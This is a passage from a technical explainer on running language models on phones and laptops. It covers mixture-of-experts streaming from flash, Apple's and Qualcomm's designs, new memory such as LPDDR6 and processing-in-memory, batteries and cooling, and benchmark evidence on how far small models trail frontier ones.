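Qualcomm is designing its newest phone chips around such models. Qualcomm's *Why agentic AI needs a completely different mobile architecture* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that activates about 3 billion per token on the company's new NPU. Mehta connects this claim to the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 6. Qualcomm also says that:

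- software will move experts between flash and working memory as needed
- the NPU supports 2-bit parameters
- the NPU's shared memory is 50% larger
- the NPU reads prompts up to 50% faster with 4-bit models

HotHardware's *Qualcomm’s NPU Upgrade Unlocks Massive 30B Parameter AI Models For Next-Gen Phones* reports that the NPU can speed up work on the KV cache for texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

Qualcomm gives no writing speed or energy use for the 30-billion-parameter model, so the figures in the table are the best available guide. Support for 2-bit parameters may matter most, because it would shrink the model to 7.5 GB. A 16 GB phone could hold that with memory left for a conversation. A 12 GB phone would have about half a gigabyte left, which the working buffers alone could fill, so most 12 GB phones would have to keep some of the experts in flash.

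### Why loading experts for every token is slow

On the MacBook Pro that ran Woods's program, fiveangle gives speeds of 17.5 GB per second for the flash storage and about 400 for the working memory, which makes the memory about 23 times as fast. A flagship phone's storage reads at about 4 GB per second, and the example phone's working memory, at 76.8, is about 19 times as fast.

A phone would take about 0.4 seconds to load all 3 billion active parameters from flash, compared with 0.02 seconds from memory. If it had to load them from flash for every token, it would generate fewer than three tokens per second.

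Shams measured something close to this on an iPhone 17 Pro Max. The Qwen model's experts take up 18 GB, so the phone kept them in flash, with a small cache in working memory. Each token needed 320 experts, which meant reading 0.57 GB from flash if none were in the cache. The phone generated 2.2 to 3.2 tokens per second in short tests and 1.8 to 2.1 in longer ones.

With 512 MiB (0.54 GB) of memory, the cache never held an expert when the phone needed it. The cache had room for 303 experts, and the software always discarded the one that had gone unused the longest. But the phone used at least 312 others before returning to any expert, so the software discarded each one shortly before its next use. When the software discarded experts at random instead, the cache held the right expert 19% of the time. With slightly more memory, 576 MiB, the original rule raised that to 39%.

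Shams calculated that even a caching rule with perfect knowledge of which experts the model would choose next would find only 68% of them in a 1 GiB cache. Guessing which experts to load next did not help much either. The guesses were right 61% of the time, but the larger cache already held the guessed experts.

The method saves memory. The app's memory use peaked at 1.9 to 2.7 GiB, less than the 4-bit example needs for its parameters alone. But in the longer tests the phone requested about 320 GB of experts from storage to write 512 tokens. Shams's program also processes the prompt one token at a time, so at about two tokens per second it would need about eight minutes to process a 1,000-token email.

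Shams estimated that the whole phone used 26.5% of its charge per hour in one such run. The estimate includes the screen, which changed brightness, so it doesn't give the energy per token. Heat was rarely a problem, probably because the processor spent much of its time waiting. Only one of the 12 requests in the memory test warmed the phone enough to trigger Shams's rule for stopping.

Laptops have more memory for the cache, but storage still slows them down. On the MacBook Pro, 71% of the experts were already in memory, but reading the rest from storage took more than half the time for each layer. Loading experts while the GPU worked could not avoid this delay, because storage and the GPU share the same path to memory, and even small transfers slowed the GPU sharply.

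Speculative decoding, tried with the same program, gave no net speedup because each guessed token needs its own experts loaded from storage. The technique suits dense models better than mixture-of-experts models like this one, since one pass through a dense model's weights can serve several tokens.

### Choosing the experts once per prompt

Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced, announced in June 2026, is stored in flash but avoids loading experts for every token. Apple says it has 20 billion parameters and uses 1 to 4 billion at a time. A small dense part of the model reads the prompt and picks one set of experts for the whole request. The phone loads them into working memory and combines them with shared parameters that are always active. The result is an ordinary dense model, much smaller than the one in flash.

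The technique is called instruction-following pruning, and 9to5Mac traces it to a study Apple published about a year earlier. The model changes which experts it uses from time to time as it writes, but most of the active parameters are shared, so each change requires moving little data.

Suppose the phone uses 4 billion parameters at 4 bits each and loads all 2 GB from flash at 4 GB per second, which takes half a second. Loading them for every token would limit the phone to two tokens per second. Loading them once for a 200-token reply adds 2.5 milliseconds per token, and memory bandwidth allows up to 38 tokens per second. The load can also be shorter than half a second, because the shared parameters can stay in memory between requests.

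Apple sets the number of active parameters in advance for each feature. Speech and dictation use 1 billion, while harder tasks can use more. The phone can keep the parameters it has already loaded and add others for a harder request.

*Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* lists Macs and the iPhone 17 Pro, Pro Max and Air as the devices for the autumn 2026 release. These phones have 12 GB of memory, according to MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple's Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced*. The restriction is a little surprising, since Shams's program kept a larger model within 3 GiB. Apple may want to leave room for other apps and a long conversation. Owners of 8 GB phones, who most need a way round the memory limit, don't get the model.

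*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* estimates that flagship phones from Samsung, Google and Motorola could run 4-bit models with up to about 4 billion parameters. Apple's model stores five times as many parameters but uses no more than about 4 billion at once.

The published quality results cover only speech. Listeners rated the model's voice at 4.15 out of 5, compared with 3.87 for Apple's existing system. For conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. In dictation, people preferred the model's transcripts 44.7% of the time and the existing system's 17.6%. The model had 1 billion active parameters in both tests.

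Apple's text results are for a different model, AFM 3 Core, which is dense and has 3 billion parameters. Graders preferred its answers to those of its 2025 predecessor on 45.6% of prompts and preferred the older model's on 23.3%. These results therefore don't show whether a model with 20 billion parameters in flash writes better text than a dense model the size of its active part. That is the main question about the design, because a dense model with 4 billion parameters would use about the same memory, bandwidth and energy.

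### The 400-billion-parameter model on an iPhone

Apple's design is a compromise between size and speed. In March 2026, the developer anemll demonstrated an iPhone 17 Pro running a 397-billion-parameter model, Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B, without regard for speed. The discussion thread *iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM* links to the developer's video on X.

Willison (2026) reported that the phone wrote 0.6 tokens per second. At that speed, the 200-token email reply would take more than five and a half minutes, not counting the time to read the email.

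The demonstration adapted Woods's laptop program. Willison (2026) reports in *Autoresearching Apple's "LLM in a Flash" to run Qwen 397B locally* that the laptop version ran at more than 5.5 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with 48 GB of memory, though the model took up 120 GB of storage. Sohail notes in *iPhone 17 Pro Successfully Demonstrated Running A 400B Large Language Model* that the phone has only 12 GB of memory and had to stream the model from storage.

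The speeds of both versions may also overstate how well the method works, because the programs can use fewer experts than the model's designers intended. In *iPhone 17 Pro Demonstrated Running a 400B LLM*, anemll explains that the model's 17 billion active parameters include 10 experts per layer plus a shared one. Woods's program used 4 of the 10. A commenter in the thread understood that the phone version also stored its experts at about 1 bit. If so, it would probably be unreliable for agents, since the laptop version had trouble with tool calls at 2 bits.

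Faster storage would raise these speeds almost in proportion. According to anemll, an M4 Max laptop runs the same model at 10 to 15 tokens per second, depending on the number of bits, and storage in the newest MacBook Pros is twice as fast as before.

Krause ran a 177-billion-parameter model on the iPhone 18 Pro at a burst speed of 16.9 tokens per second. Loading all 6.7 billion active parameters from flash for each token, at 4 bits per parameter, would have required about 57 GB per second, many times what phone storage can deliver. Most of those parameters must therefore have come from working memory, and the model probably reused the same experts from one token to the next.

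### How far each method goes

The table shows how each method affects each limit. Unless otherwise noted, the starting point is the 8-billion-parameter example at 4 bits, which uses about 0.5 joules per token.

| Method | Working memory | Data read per token | Energy per token | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per parameter | 2 GB instead of 4 | 2 GB instead of 4 | About 0.33 J (estimate) | Lower scores, even after special training |
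| About 1 bit per parameter | 1.1 GB instead of 4 | 1.1 GB instead of 4 | 0.24 J (measured) | Larger losses, worst in tool calls |
| Speculative decoding | 0.8 to 0.9 GB extra | 1.5 GB instead of 4, at 80% acceptance | About 0.4 J (estimate, for a 26% speed-up) | Memory for the draft model |
| Mixture of experts, 30 billion with 3 billion active | 15 GB, the same as a dense 30-billion model | 1.5 GB instead of 15 | 0.19 J instead of 1.9 J (estimate) | Too large for most phones |
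| Experts from flash for every token | 2 to 3 GB for a 35-billion model | Up to 0.57 GB from flash, plus the rest from memory | Unknown | 2 to 3 tokens per second |
| Experts from flash once per prompt | 0.5 to 2 GB for a 20-billion model at 4 bits | 0.5 to 2 GB | 0.06 to 0.25 J (estimate) | Fixed experts for long stretches of text |

The last estimate assumes that energy use falls in proportion to the number of active parameters. Small models use more energy than it implies, because the phone uses some energy on every token regardless of the model's size.

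Some of the methods combine well. A 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model at 2 bits would read only 0.75 GB per token and need half as much memory. Others combine less well. Speculative decoding helps less once the parameters are very small, and almost not at all when each guess needs its own experts from flash. But it is the only method in the table that also reduces reads of the KV cache, because the main model can read the cache once for all the guesses in a round. That makes it more useful in long conversations, where smaller parameters help least.

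## What will new memory, batteries and cooling change?

New hardware will speed up short answers much more than long ones. LPDDR6, the next generation of phone memory, would raise the example phone's bandwidth by about half but a hot phone's speed by only about 6%. Memory chips that do some of the arithmetic themselves could triple the speed of short answers and make long ones about a third faster, but few phones will have them before the 2030s. Better batteries let a phone write more on each charge but don't make it write faster.

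### Ten years of growth

Processors have improved much faster than the memory, batteries and cooling they depend on. ABI Research, a technology research firm, estimates that AI computing speed grows by 30 to 50% a year and memory bandwidth by no more than 10%. Over ten years, those rates would multiply computing speed by 14 to 58 and bandwidth by at most 2.6.

The table uses ABI Research's rate for the processor. For everything else, it compares the iPhone 7 from 2016 with the iPhone 18 Pro from 2026, using the example figure of 76.8 GB per second for the newer phone's bandwidth.

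| Limit | 2016 | 2026 | Growth over ten years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed for AI | – | – | 14 to 58 times | 30 to 50% |
| Memory size | 2 GB | 12 GB | 6 times | 20% |
| Memory bandwidth | 25.6 GB/s | 76.8 GB/s | 3 times | 12% |
| Battery energy | 7.5 Wh | 15.6 Wh | 2.1 times | 8% |
| Heat the case can give off | 3.7 W | 4.3 W | 1.2 times | 2% |

The last row is a calculation that assumes a 25°C room and a case heated evenly to 42°C. In still air, a warm surface gives off roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is hotter than the room. The case has an area of about 215 square centimetres on the iPhone 7 and about 255 on the iPhone 17 Pro, which stands in for the newest model.

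Phones' heat output has barely changed because the temperature that skin can tolerate is fixed and a phone cannot get much bigger and still fit in a pocket. Krause's hour-long test implied about 5.5 watts for an iPhone 18 Pro. That is more than the calculation gives for a 42°C case, so the phone's case probably got hotter than that. At 45°C, the calculation gives 5.1 watts.

Battery energy doubled partly because phones got bigger. The iPhone 17 Pro weighs about 50% more than the iPhone 7. Memory size grew second fastest, after computing speed, but the 2026 shortage has interrupted that growth.

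Apart from heat itself, the energy needed to move each bit matters more for a hot phone than any of these rates. Samsung said in 2022 that LPDDR5X could use about 20% less power than LPDDR5. In 2024 it said a faster LPDDR5X was 25% more power-efficient than the previous version, and it claims a further gain of up to 21% for LPDDR6. Together, these gains would nearly halve the energy per bit. Bandwidth more than doubled over the same generations, from 51.2 to 114 GB per second, so memory running at full speed would draw about a fifth more power than before. Samsung's claims describe the best cases, so the real increase is probably larger.

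### LPDDR6

LPDDR6 gets most of its first gain from a wider path to memory. Samsung tested its 16 GB LPDDR6 chip with Qualcomm's Snapdragon 8 Elite Extreme Gen 6 at up to 10.7 billion transfers per second on each wire, as reported by Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자 메모리 LPDDR6, 퀄컴 차세대 AP서 세계 최초 검증*. The fastest LPDDR5X already reaches that rate. But a phone's LPDDR5X path is 64 bits wide, while four of LPDDR6's 24-bit channels make 96. One bit in nine carries error checks and other housekeeping, which leaves:

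10.67 billion × 96 ÷ 8 × 8/9 = 114 GB per second

The fastest LPDDR5X reaches about 85 GB per second. The standard also allows higher rates, and TweakTown reports that SK hynix is aiming for 14.4 billion transfers per second. At that rate, the same path would carry 154 GB per second, twice the example phone's bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth of 114 GB per second raises the 8-billion-parameter example's maximum writing speed from 19 tokens per second to 28. If software still reaches two thirds of the maximum, the model writes short replies at 19 tokens per second instead of 13.

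Most of the gain disappears once the phone is hot. If LPDDR6 moves 21% more data per joule, the energy per bit falls from 5 picojoules to about 4.1. Moving the example's 4 GB then takes 0.13 joules instead of 0.16, and the total per token falls from 0.5 joules to 0.47. At 4 watts, the phone can write 8.5 tokens per second instead of 8.

Xiaomi's 18 Fold, a folding phone, and its Pad 9 Pro Max tablet were to be the first devices with LPDDR6 memory, according to Notebookcheck's *Xiaomi 18 Fold set to debut CXMT's new LPDDR6 memory*. *China's CXMT Starts LPDDR6 Mass Production Ahead Of Samsung & SK Hynix* (Killian, 2026) reports that CXMT, the Chinese supplier, began mass production before its larger Korean rivals. Hardware Compass' *Xiaomi 18 Fold* (2026) lists a September launch and a memory speed of 10,667 million transfers per second, well below the standard's limit.

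If Xiaomi kept to that date, buyers in December 2026 can get LPDDR6 in an expensive folding phone and a tablet, and perhaps in a few phones with Qualcomm's newest chip. *Samsung validates faster LPDDR6 RAM for Galaxy S27 Ultra's Snapdragon chip* (Farooqui, 2026) links that chip to Samsung's next flagship, but only from rumours.

LPDDR6 may cost about 20% more than LPDDR5X, according to a rumour Sohail reports in *LPDDR6 RAM rumored to be 20 percent more expensive than LPDDR5X RAM*. The website rates the rumour as only 55% likely. That increase would be easy to absorb in a $1,200 phone but hard in a cheap one, where memory and flash already make up most of the cost of the parts.

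### Arithmetic inside the memory

A DRAM chip stores data in many separate banks. All of them could deliver data at once, but the path to the processor is too narrow to carry it all. Processing in memory (PIM) puts a small arithmetic unit beside each bank, so most parameters never leave the chip.

Samsung presented a version for phones and laptops, LPDDR5X-PIM, on 25 August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on processor design. ServeTheHome's *Samsung LPDDR5X-PIM at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) describes how it multiplies a table of parameters by a list of values:

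1. The processor sends the values to small registers beside the banks and switches the memory into a mode in which all the banks work together.
2. Each unit reads parameters from its own bank, multiplies them by the values and adds up the products.
3. The processor switches the memory back to ordinary operation and reads the sums.

Only the values and the sums travel between the memory and the processor. Inside the memory, the units can read 614 GB per second, eight times the 76.8 GB per second that the same package can send out. At 4 bits per parameter, that is about 1.2 trillion parameters per second. Each parameter needs one multiplication and one addition, so the units need to perform about 2.4 trillion operations per second, which is the speed Samsung gives.

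Samsung measured the effect on real chips by running Llama 3.1 8B on its own accelerator for small devices, once with ordinary LPDDR5X memory and once with LPDDR5X-PIM. The model used 4-bit parameters and 8-bit intermediate values. With LPDDR5X-PIM it generated 81.3 tokens per second instead of 27.0, three times as fast. But the whole task, with a context of 320 tokens, was only 2.3 times as fast, taking 5.4 seconds instead of 12.3.

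The two gains differ because part of the task did not speed up. If both speeds are for decode, the times fit an answer of about 280 tokens plus 2 seconds of other work:

- ordinary memory: 280 ÷ 27.0 + 2 = 12.4 seconds
- PIM: 280 ÷ 81.3 + 2 = 5.4 seconds

Most of those 2 seconds probably went to reading the prompt, which the main processor still does because the units in memory are much too slow. At 2.4 trillion operations per second, they would take 27 seconds to read a 4,000-token report that a phone's NPU could read in 4 seconds.

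Even with PIM, reading the prompt can take up most of the remaining time, according to simulations in *CD-PIM* (Lin, Fang and colleagues, 2026). On a simulated iPhone 15 Pro with PIM, a 13-billion-parameter model given a 2,048-token prompt and writing a 128-token answer spent 65% of the total time reading the prompt. Long answers gain far more from PIM. On a simulated Nvidia board, a 1-billion-parameter model finished a 2,048-token answer in 3.5 seconds instead of 35.7, using a more elaborate design than Samsung's.

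The threefold gain in writing speed is well short of the eightfold gain in bandwidth. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *LP5X-PIM Sim*, simulated Samsung's design for the company and got at most a 6.2-fold speedup on the multiplications alone. This is less than eightfold because sending in the values, switching modes and reading out the sums also take time. On a real phone, the processor must also pause between blocks of work to keep its commands in order. With a pause of 150 billionths of a second, the speedup was a little over fivefold for most number formats, but 4.1-fold for 4-bit parameters with 16-bit intermediate values, the format that made NPUs fastest with a 7-billion-parameter model.

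If the multiplications in Samsung's test ran five times as fast, then about 6 of the original 37 milliseconds per token went on work that PIM did not speed up, which would be enough to reduce a fivefold gain to a threefold one.

Samsung's test system must also have had more memory bandwidth than the example phone. Writing 27 tokens per second with a 4 GB model means reading at least 108 GB per second, more than one package of ordinary LPDDR5X can deliver. Only the relative speedup therefore applies to the phone, and a threefold gain would take it from 13 tokens per second to about 39.

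Samsung says PIM fits the existing package and works with existing memory controllers (Kwon, 2026, *삼성전자, 메모리 안에서 AI 연산…LPDDR5X-PIM 성능 공개*). Hwang Ga-ram, who gave the talk, argued that the stacked memory used in data centres is not always the best choice now that language models are getting smaller and more efficient. Money Today's *"Too Expensive HBM"... Samsung Targets AI Niche Market with Low-Power DRAM* (2026) reports that Samsung is aiming at phones, PCs, cars and robots, which are sensitive to the price of memory.

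The first of at least three obstacles is accuracy. An audience member pointed out that PIM gives slightly different results from ordinary memory, and Samsung confirmed this without saying how large the difference is, according to Gear Live's *Samsung Put a Processor Inside Your Phone's RAM* (2026).

The arithmetic units also take up space that could hold data. An earlier Samsung design for data centres halved the capacity of each chip, according to *LP-Spec* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In the new design, Samsung no longer has to remove banks to make room for the units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), but the units still need some area, which matters when memory is scarce.

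In current processing-in-memory (PIM) designs, the processor cannot use the memory while the PIM units are working. A phone's screen and apps need it constantly, and a language model running in the background already makes apps stutter. Lin and colleagues propose splitting each memory bank so that one half serves the processor while the other does arithmetic. A proposal by He and colleagues would keep some ordinary memory chips beside the PIM ones. Both groups have only simulated their designs.

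PIM and speculative decoding also work poorly together. In He and colleagues' simulation, PIM on four chips was 4.25 times as fast as a phone's NPU when the model processed one token at a time. This advantage shrank sharply as the number of guessed tokens rose to 16, because the extra tokens added only arithmetic.

### Does PIM loosen the heat limit?

Processing-in-memory (PIM) is the only new kind of memory that clearly reduces the energy used to move data. Moving data within a memory chip takes about 15% of the energy of sending it off the chip, according to He and colleagues. *Processor Memory Integration* (Wittig, 2026), a talk from the chip maker AMD, gives a saving of more than 85% for data-centre memory. Neither figure was measured on LPDDR5X-PIM, and both may come from the same source, so they are not independent evidence of savings in phones. Samsung (2023) also took its 85% figure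 from AMD.

If memory used 15% as much energy, the example's memory energy would fall from 0.16 joules per token to 0.02, and the total would fall from 0.5 to 0.36. A phone that can give off 4 watts of heat would then generate 11 tokens per second instead of 8.

Short answers would heat the phone faster than they do now. At 39 tokens per second and 0.36 joules per token, the phone would draw 14 watts and reach 42°C after about 100 seconds instead of five minutes. By then it would have generated about 3,900 tokens, almost the same number as today.

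This calculation also shows that better memory alone can help only a little. If moving the parameters took no energy, each token in the example would still take 0.34 joules, and a hot phone could write no more than 12 tokens per second. Larger gains have to come from the processor, the software that keeps it switched on, or a smaller model.

### Wider and stacked memory

Memory can also deliver more data by using many more wires, each running more slowly. Slower signals need less voltage, and the wires are shorter if the memory sits close to the processor. Lower voltage and shorter wires both reduce the energy per bit.

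The most ambitious version is a phone-sized form of the HBM used in data centres. ABI Research expects it to reach 400 to 800 GB per second, up to ten times the bandwidth of LPDDR5X, at four to six times the cost per gigabyte. (ABI's page gives these speeds in gigabits, but the comparison only works in gigabytes.) Four gigabytes, just enough for the example's parameters, would cost as much as 16 to 24 GB of ordinary memory. A phone could use a small amount of fast memory for the model and ordinary memory for everything else.

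HBM would also draw more power. According to Wittig, up to 90% of the power HBM uses can go to moving data, largely sideways across the chips, so stacking alone does not make memory efficient.

According to ABI Research, Samsung is developing a cheaper compromise called Low-Power Wide DRAM, which targets about 200 GB per second and is planned to launch in 2028. *Low Latency Wide DRAM Adopts HBM's Integrated Design To Enable On-Device AI* (Sohail, 2026) describes a similar design that is intended to provide 1.5 times the bandwidth and run cooler. These are targets, and no phone on sale has either kind of memory.

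At 200 GB per second, the example phone could write at most 50 tokens per second. If the design also halved the energy per bit, total energy per token would fall to 0.42 joules and the phone, when hot, would write 9.5 tokens per second. Without that saving, it would stay at 8 tokens per second when hot.

Many phones already stack their memory on top of the processor. This keeps the wires short, but heat from the processor has to pass through the memory, and DRAM must refresh its contents more often when it is hot. Counterpoint Research's *Memory Innovation Crucial to Success of Agentic AI Era* (2025) suggests that wide connections could let phone makers move the memory into a separate package, which would make the processor easier to cool.

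### Batteries and cooling

Most phone batteries store lithium in a graphite electrode. Silicon can hold about ten times as much lithium per gram, but it swells to several times its size during charging and cracks after repeated use. Silicon-carbon batteries embed small amounts of silicon in carbon, which absorbs the swelling. The whole battery holds perhaps 10 to 20% more energy in the same space.

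The OnePlus 15 has a silicon-carbon battery of 7,300 milliamp-hours, or about 28 watt-hours. The example model can generate 20,000 tokens on a tenth of that charge, compared with 14,000 on a tenth of the charge in a 5,000 milliamp-hour phone. Transport rules are stricter for battery cells above 20 watt-hours, which partly explains why so many phones stop at 5,000 milliamp-hours (19.25 watt-hours) and why some makers fit smaller batteries outside China. A larger battery doesn't raise the heat limit, so it helps more with an agent that works in short steps all day than with one long answer.

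The Pixel 5 could sustain about 3.4 watts, while a case the size of an iPhone 17 Pro that spread heat perfectly evenly could sustain 4.3. A vapor chamber can therefore raise sustained power by about a quarter at most, and phones that have one already get part of that gain.

This limit does not apply to fans. Blowing half a litre of air per second through a phone removes about 6 watts if the air warms by 10°C, which would more than double the power the example phone can sustain. Some gaming phones have fans, but these require vents, make noise and add thickness, which most buyers do not want.

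### When ordinary devices will have them

A new part spreads only as fast as people replace their devices. If people keep phones for four years, the share of phones in use that have the part is roughly the average share of phones sold with it over the last four years.

Kwon reports that Omdia expects LPDDR6 to make up 3% of low-power memory shipments in 2027 and 39% in 2030. If that share rises by the same amount each year, including after 2030, a tenth of phones in use would have LPDDR6 at the end of 2029 and half would during 2033. Phones will probably reach those levels about a year later, because Omdia's figures also cover memory for other devices and expensive phones have more memory than cheap ones.

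ABI Research expects no large-scale use of processing-in-memory (PIM) before 2030. If phones began using it that year and it spread as fast as LPDDR6, it would be in a tenth of phones in use by about 2033 and half by about 2037. These dates are optimistic because LPDDR6 will replace its predecessor, while PIM is an extra that phone makers can leave out. ServeTheHome thinks PIM needs a large customer to adopt it first.

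The other dates in the table are rougher estimates. The speed columns are for the example model on a phone.

| Technology | First products | A tenth of phones in use | Half of phones in use | Speed of short answers | Speed when hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR6 | 2026 | About 2030 | About 2034 | 1.5 times | 6% faster |
| Wide mobile memory | 2028 (planned) | Mid-2030s | After 2040, if ever | Up to 2.6 times | 0 to 19% faster |
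| PIM | 2027, in laptops | 2033 or later | 2037 or later | About 3 times | About 37% faster |
| Silicon-carbon batteries | 2023 | About 2027 | Early 2030s | No change | No change |
| Vapor chambers | Already common | Probably already | About 2030 | No change | Up to a quarter faster |
| Fans in phones | Gaming phones | Unlikely | Unlikely | No change | More than twice as fast |

Silicon-carbon batteries will spread sooner if Apple and Samsung adopt them. Prices will affect how soon all the new memory spreads. For example, if phones become so expensive that people keep them for five years instead of four, LPDDR6 will reach half of phones in use about six months later than it otherwise would.

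Laptops may get PIM first. Samsung is developing GAIA, a chip for AI PCs that should use LPDDR5X-PIM and could enter mass production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 4nm GAIA Could Mark First PIM Commercialization in AI PCs* (2026). Samsung has reportedly given prototypes to Lenovo and HP. A plugged-in laptop would also gain more than a phone, because bandwidth, not heat, limits its speed. Tripling the writing speed would take the example model on a machine like the RTX Spark from 50 tokens per second to 150, but heat would limit it to about 120. One chip from one supplier is unlikely to reach a tenth of the laptops in use before the mid-2030s.

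## How much ability fits in a small model, and how fast is that growing?

On public tests, the best models that fit on a gaming graphics card do about as well as the world's best models did 6 to 12 months earlier. The best models for a 12 GB phone are probably about a year and a half behind the world's best. Both gaps are wider for factual questions and long agent tasks. Many of the best scores also depend on long reasoning, which phones are least able to sustain.

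### Why the same gigabytes hold more each year

A 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter regardless of how it was trained, but its ability depends on its training.

Training on more text is one way to get better parameter values. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study, found that a fixed training budget produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. That rule doesn't count the computing needed to run the model afterwards, so a developer who wants a small model can keep training it for much longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and recent models have used about 20 times as much as Chinchilla recommended. For the 8-billion-parameter example, that would be about 3 trillion tokens.

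The quality of the training text also matters. Microsoft trained Phi-4, a model with 15 billion parameters, partly on text that larger models had written for the purpose. It scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions. Qwen 2.5 32B, which is more than twice the size and was released three months earlier, scored 47%.

In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce a large "teacher" model's written answers, or the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token, which contains more information than the correct token alone. Some developers use several teachers, as the Institute of Foundation Models did for a model with 0.9 billion parameters, according to Baseten's *K2-Horizon-0.9B*. Distillation also helps explain why small models follow the best ones at a fairly steady distance, since a teacher has to exist before a small model can learn from it.

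In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as math or coding problems. Training then strengthens the behavior that led to correct answers.

Three models of the same size show how much these methods add. DeepSeek distilled its large R1 model into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and Alibaba used reinforcement learning to make QwQ-32B. The scores come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, the multiple-choice test that Apple used. The last column is a combined score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models.

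| Model | Released | Method | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | September 2024 | Ordinary training | 47 | 70 | 26 |
| DeepSeek R1 (Qwen 32B) | January 2025 | Distillation | 62 | 74 | 41 |
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | Reinforcement learning | 59 | 76 | 48 |

The index score nearly doubled in six months with no increase in memory use. But the two later models reason at length before they answer, so part of the gain comes from writing more tokens. The gain was smallest on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge than the other two tests do.

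### How far a gaming GPU trails the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long models that run on one gaming GPU take to match the frontier, meaning the best models available at a given time.

The researchers first worked out the largest model that fits, allowing for 4-bit parameters, a cache for 8,000 tokens and 2 GiB of overhead. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has 24 GB of memory, and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. They then took the best open-weight model below the limit at each date, drew a straight line through its scores over time, and did the same for the frontier. The average horizontal distance between the lines is the lag:

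| Test | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers | 12.4 months |

The first three results are not independent, because the index at that time included the other two tests. The longest lag is on the only measure that reflects what users prefer, but the small models were catching up there, gaining 125 rating points a year while the frontier gained 80.

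The size limit may be too low because Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for the cache, 13 times what Llama 3.1 8B would need for the same text at 8 bits. That much suits older designs, in which every head stores its own keys and values. A 32 GB card can therefore probably hold a somewhat larger model, which would shorten the lag.

Most later measurements cover open-weight models in general, including many too large to run on a laptop. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, compared with an October 2025 estimate of three months. The gap was six to seven months for cybersecurity skills and about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture.

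Studies differ on whether open models are catching up with closed ones. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that open models took 8.5 months to match the first closed reasoning model and 4.8 months to match the first closed agent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the leading closed model's advantage grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The results are compatible because open models can match a given closed model sooner than before while the newest closed models move further ahead.

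Scores from 2026 suggest the lag for a gaming GPU has stayed within the 2025 range. On Epoch AI's combined scale of ability, the hosted version of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B scored 144.9 in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score by April 2025, ten months earlier. The confidence interval for the Qwen score is 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months longer or shorter.

### How many ordinary questions local models can answer

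Most people don't ask questions that need a frontier model. *Intelligence Per Watt*, by Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, cites OpenAI data showing that 77% of ChatGPT requests were for practical guidance, information or help with writing. The Stanford-led team tested whether local models can handle such requests.

The study tested more than 20 local models on about a million standalone questions, taken from real ChatGPT conversations, a collection of reasoning problems and two exam-style benchmarks. For chat questions, which have no single right answer, another model judged whether the local answer was at least as good as one from GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the rest, the answer had to match the correct one.

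Local models answered 88.7% of the questions accurately, and accuracy rose 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025, from 23.2% to 71.3% according to the full paper. Because 88.7% is higher than the 2025 figure, it is probably the share of questions that at least one of the local models gets right, which is more than someone with a single model could expect.

The study also defines a measure of efficiency:

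intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power draw

This measure rose 5.3-fold in two years, with better models contributing a 3.1-fold gain and better chips a 1.7-fold gain. But the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 1.5 times as high on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre GPU, as on an Apple M4 Max laptop chip.

Intelligence per watt can mislead anyone who runs a model on a battery, because it leaves out time. Suppose two models are both right 80% of the time and both draw 5 watts, but one answers in 10 seconds and the other reasons for 100. Their intelligence per watt is the same, but the second uses ten times as much energy per answer.

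The results are weak evidence about phones, because the team tested none and counted a model as local if it had up to 20 billion active parameters. Their list includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which needs about 60 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. They also left out tool use, long documents and tasks with many steps.

### How fast ability per parameter is growing

*Densing Law of LLMs*, by a team from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest, estimates the growth directly. The team trained reference models of several sizes and fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size. For any other model, they used the curve to find how many parameters a reference model would need for the same score:

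density = parameters a reference model would need ÷ parameters the model has

A 4-billion-parameter model that performs like an 8-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2. "Densing Law of LLMs" found that the highest density among open-weight models doubled about every 3.5 months. The paper's first version, from 2024, gave about three months. Each doubling halves the number of parameters needed for a given score, so at the 3.5-month rate that number shrinks almost elevenfold in a year.

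Later models offer a rough check of the law. Hunyuan-4B, a model with 4.2 billion parameters that Tencent released in August 2025, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond. Qwen 2.5 32B, released eleven months earlier and about eight times as large, scored 47%. That reduction in size is close to what the law predicts. But the law failed badly on MMLU-Pro, where Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Qwen 2.5 32B scored 70%.

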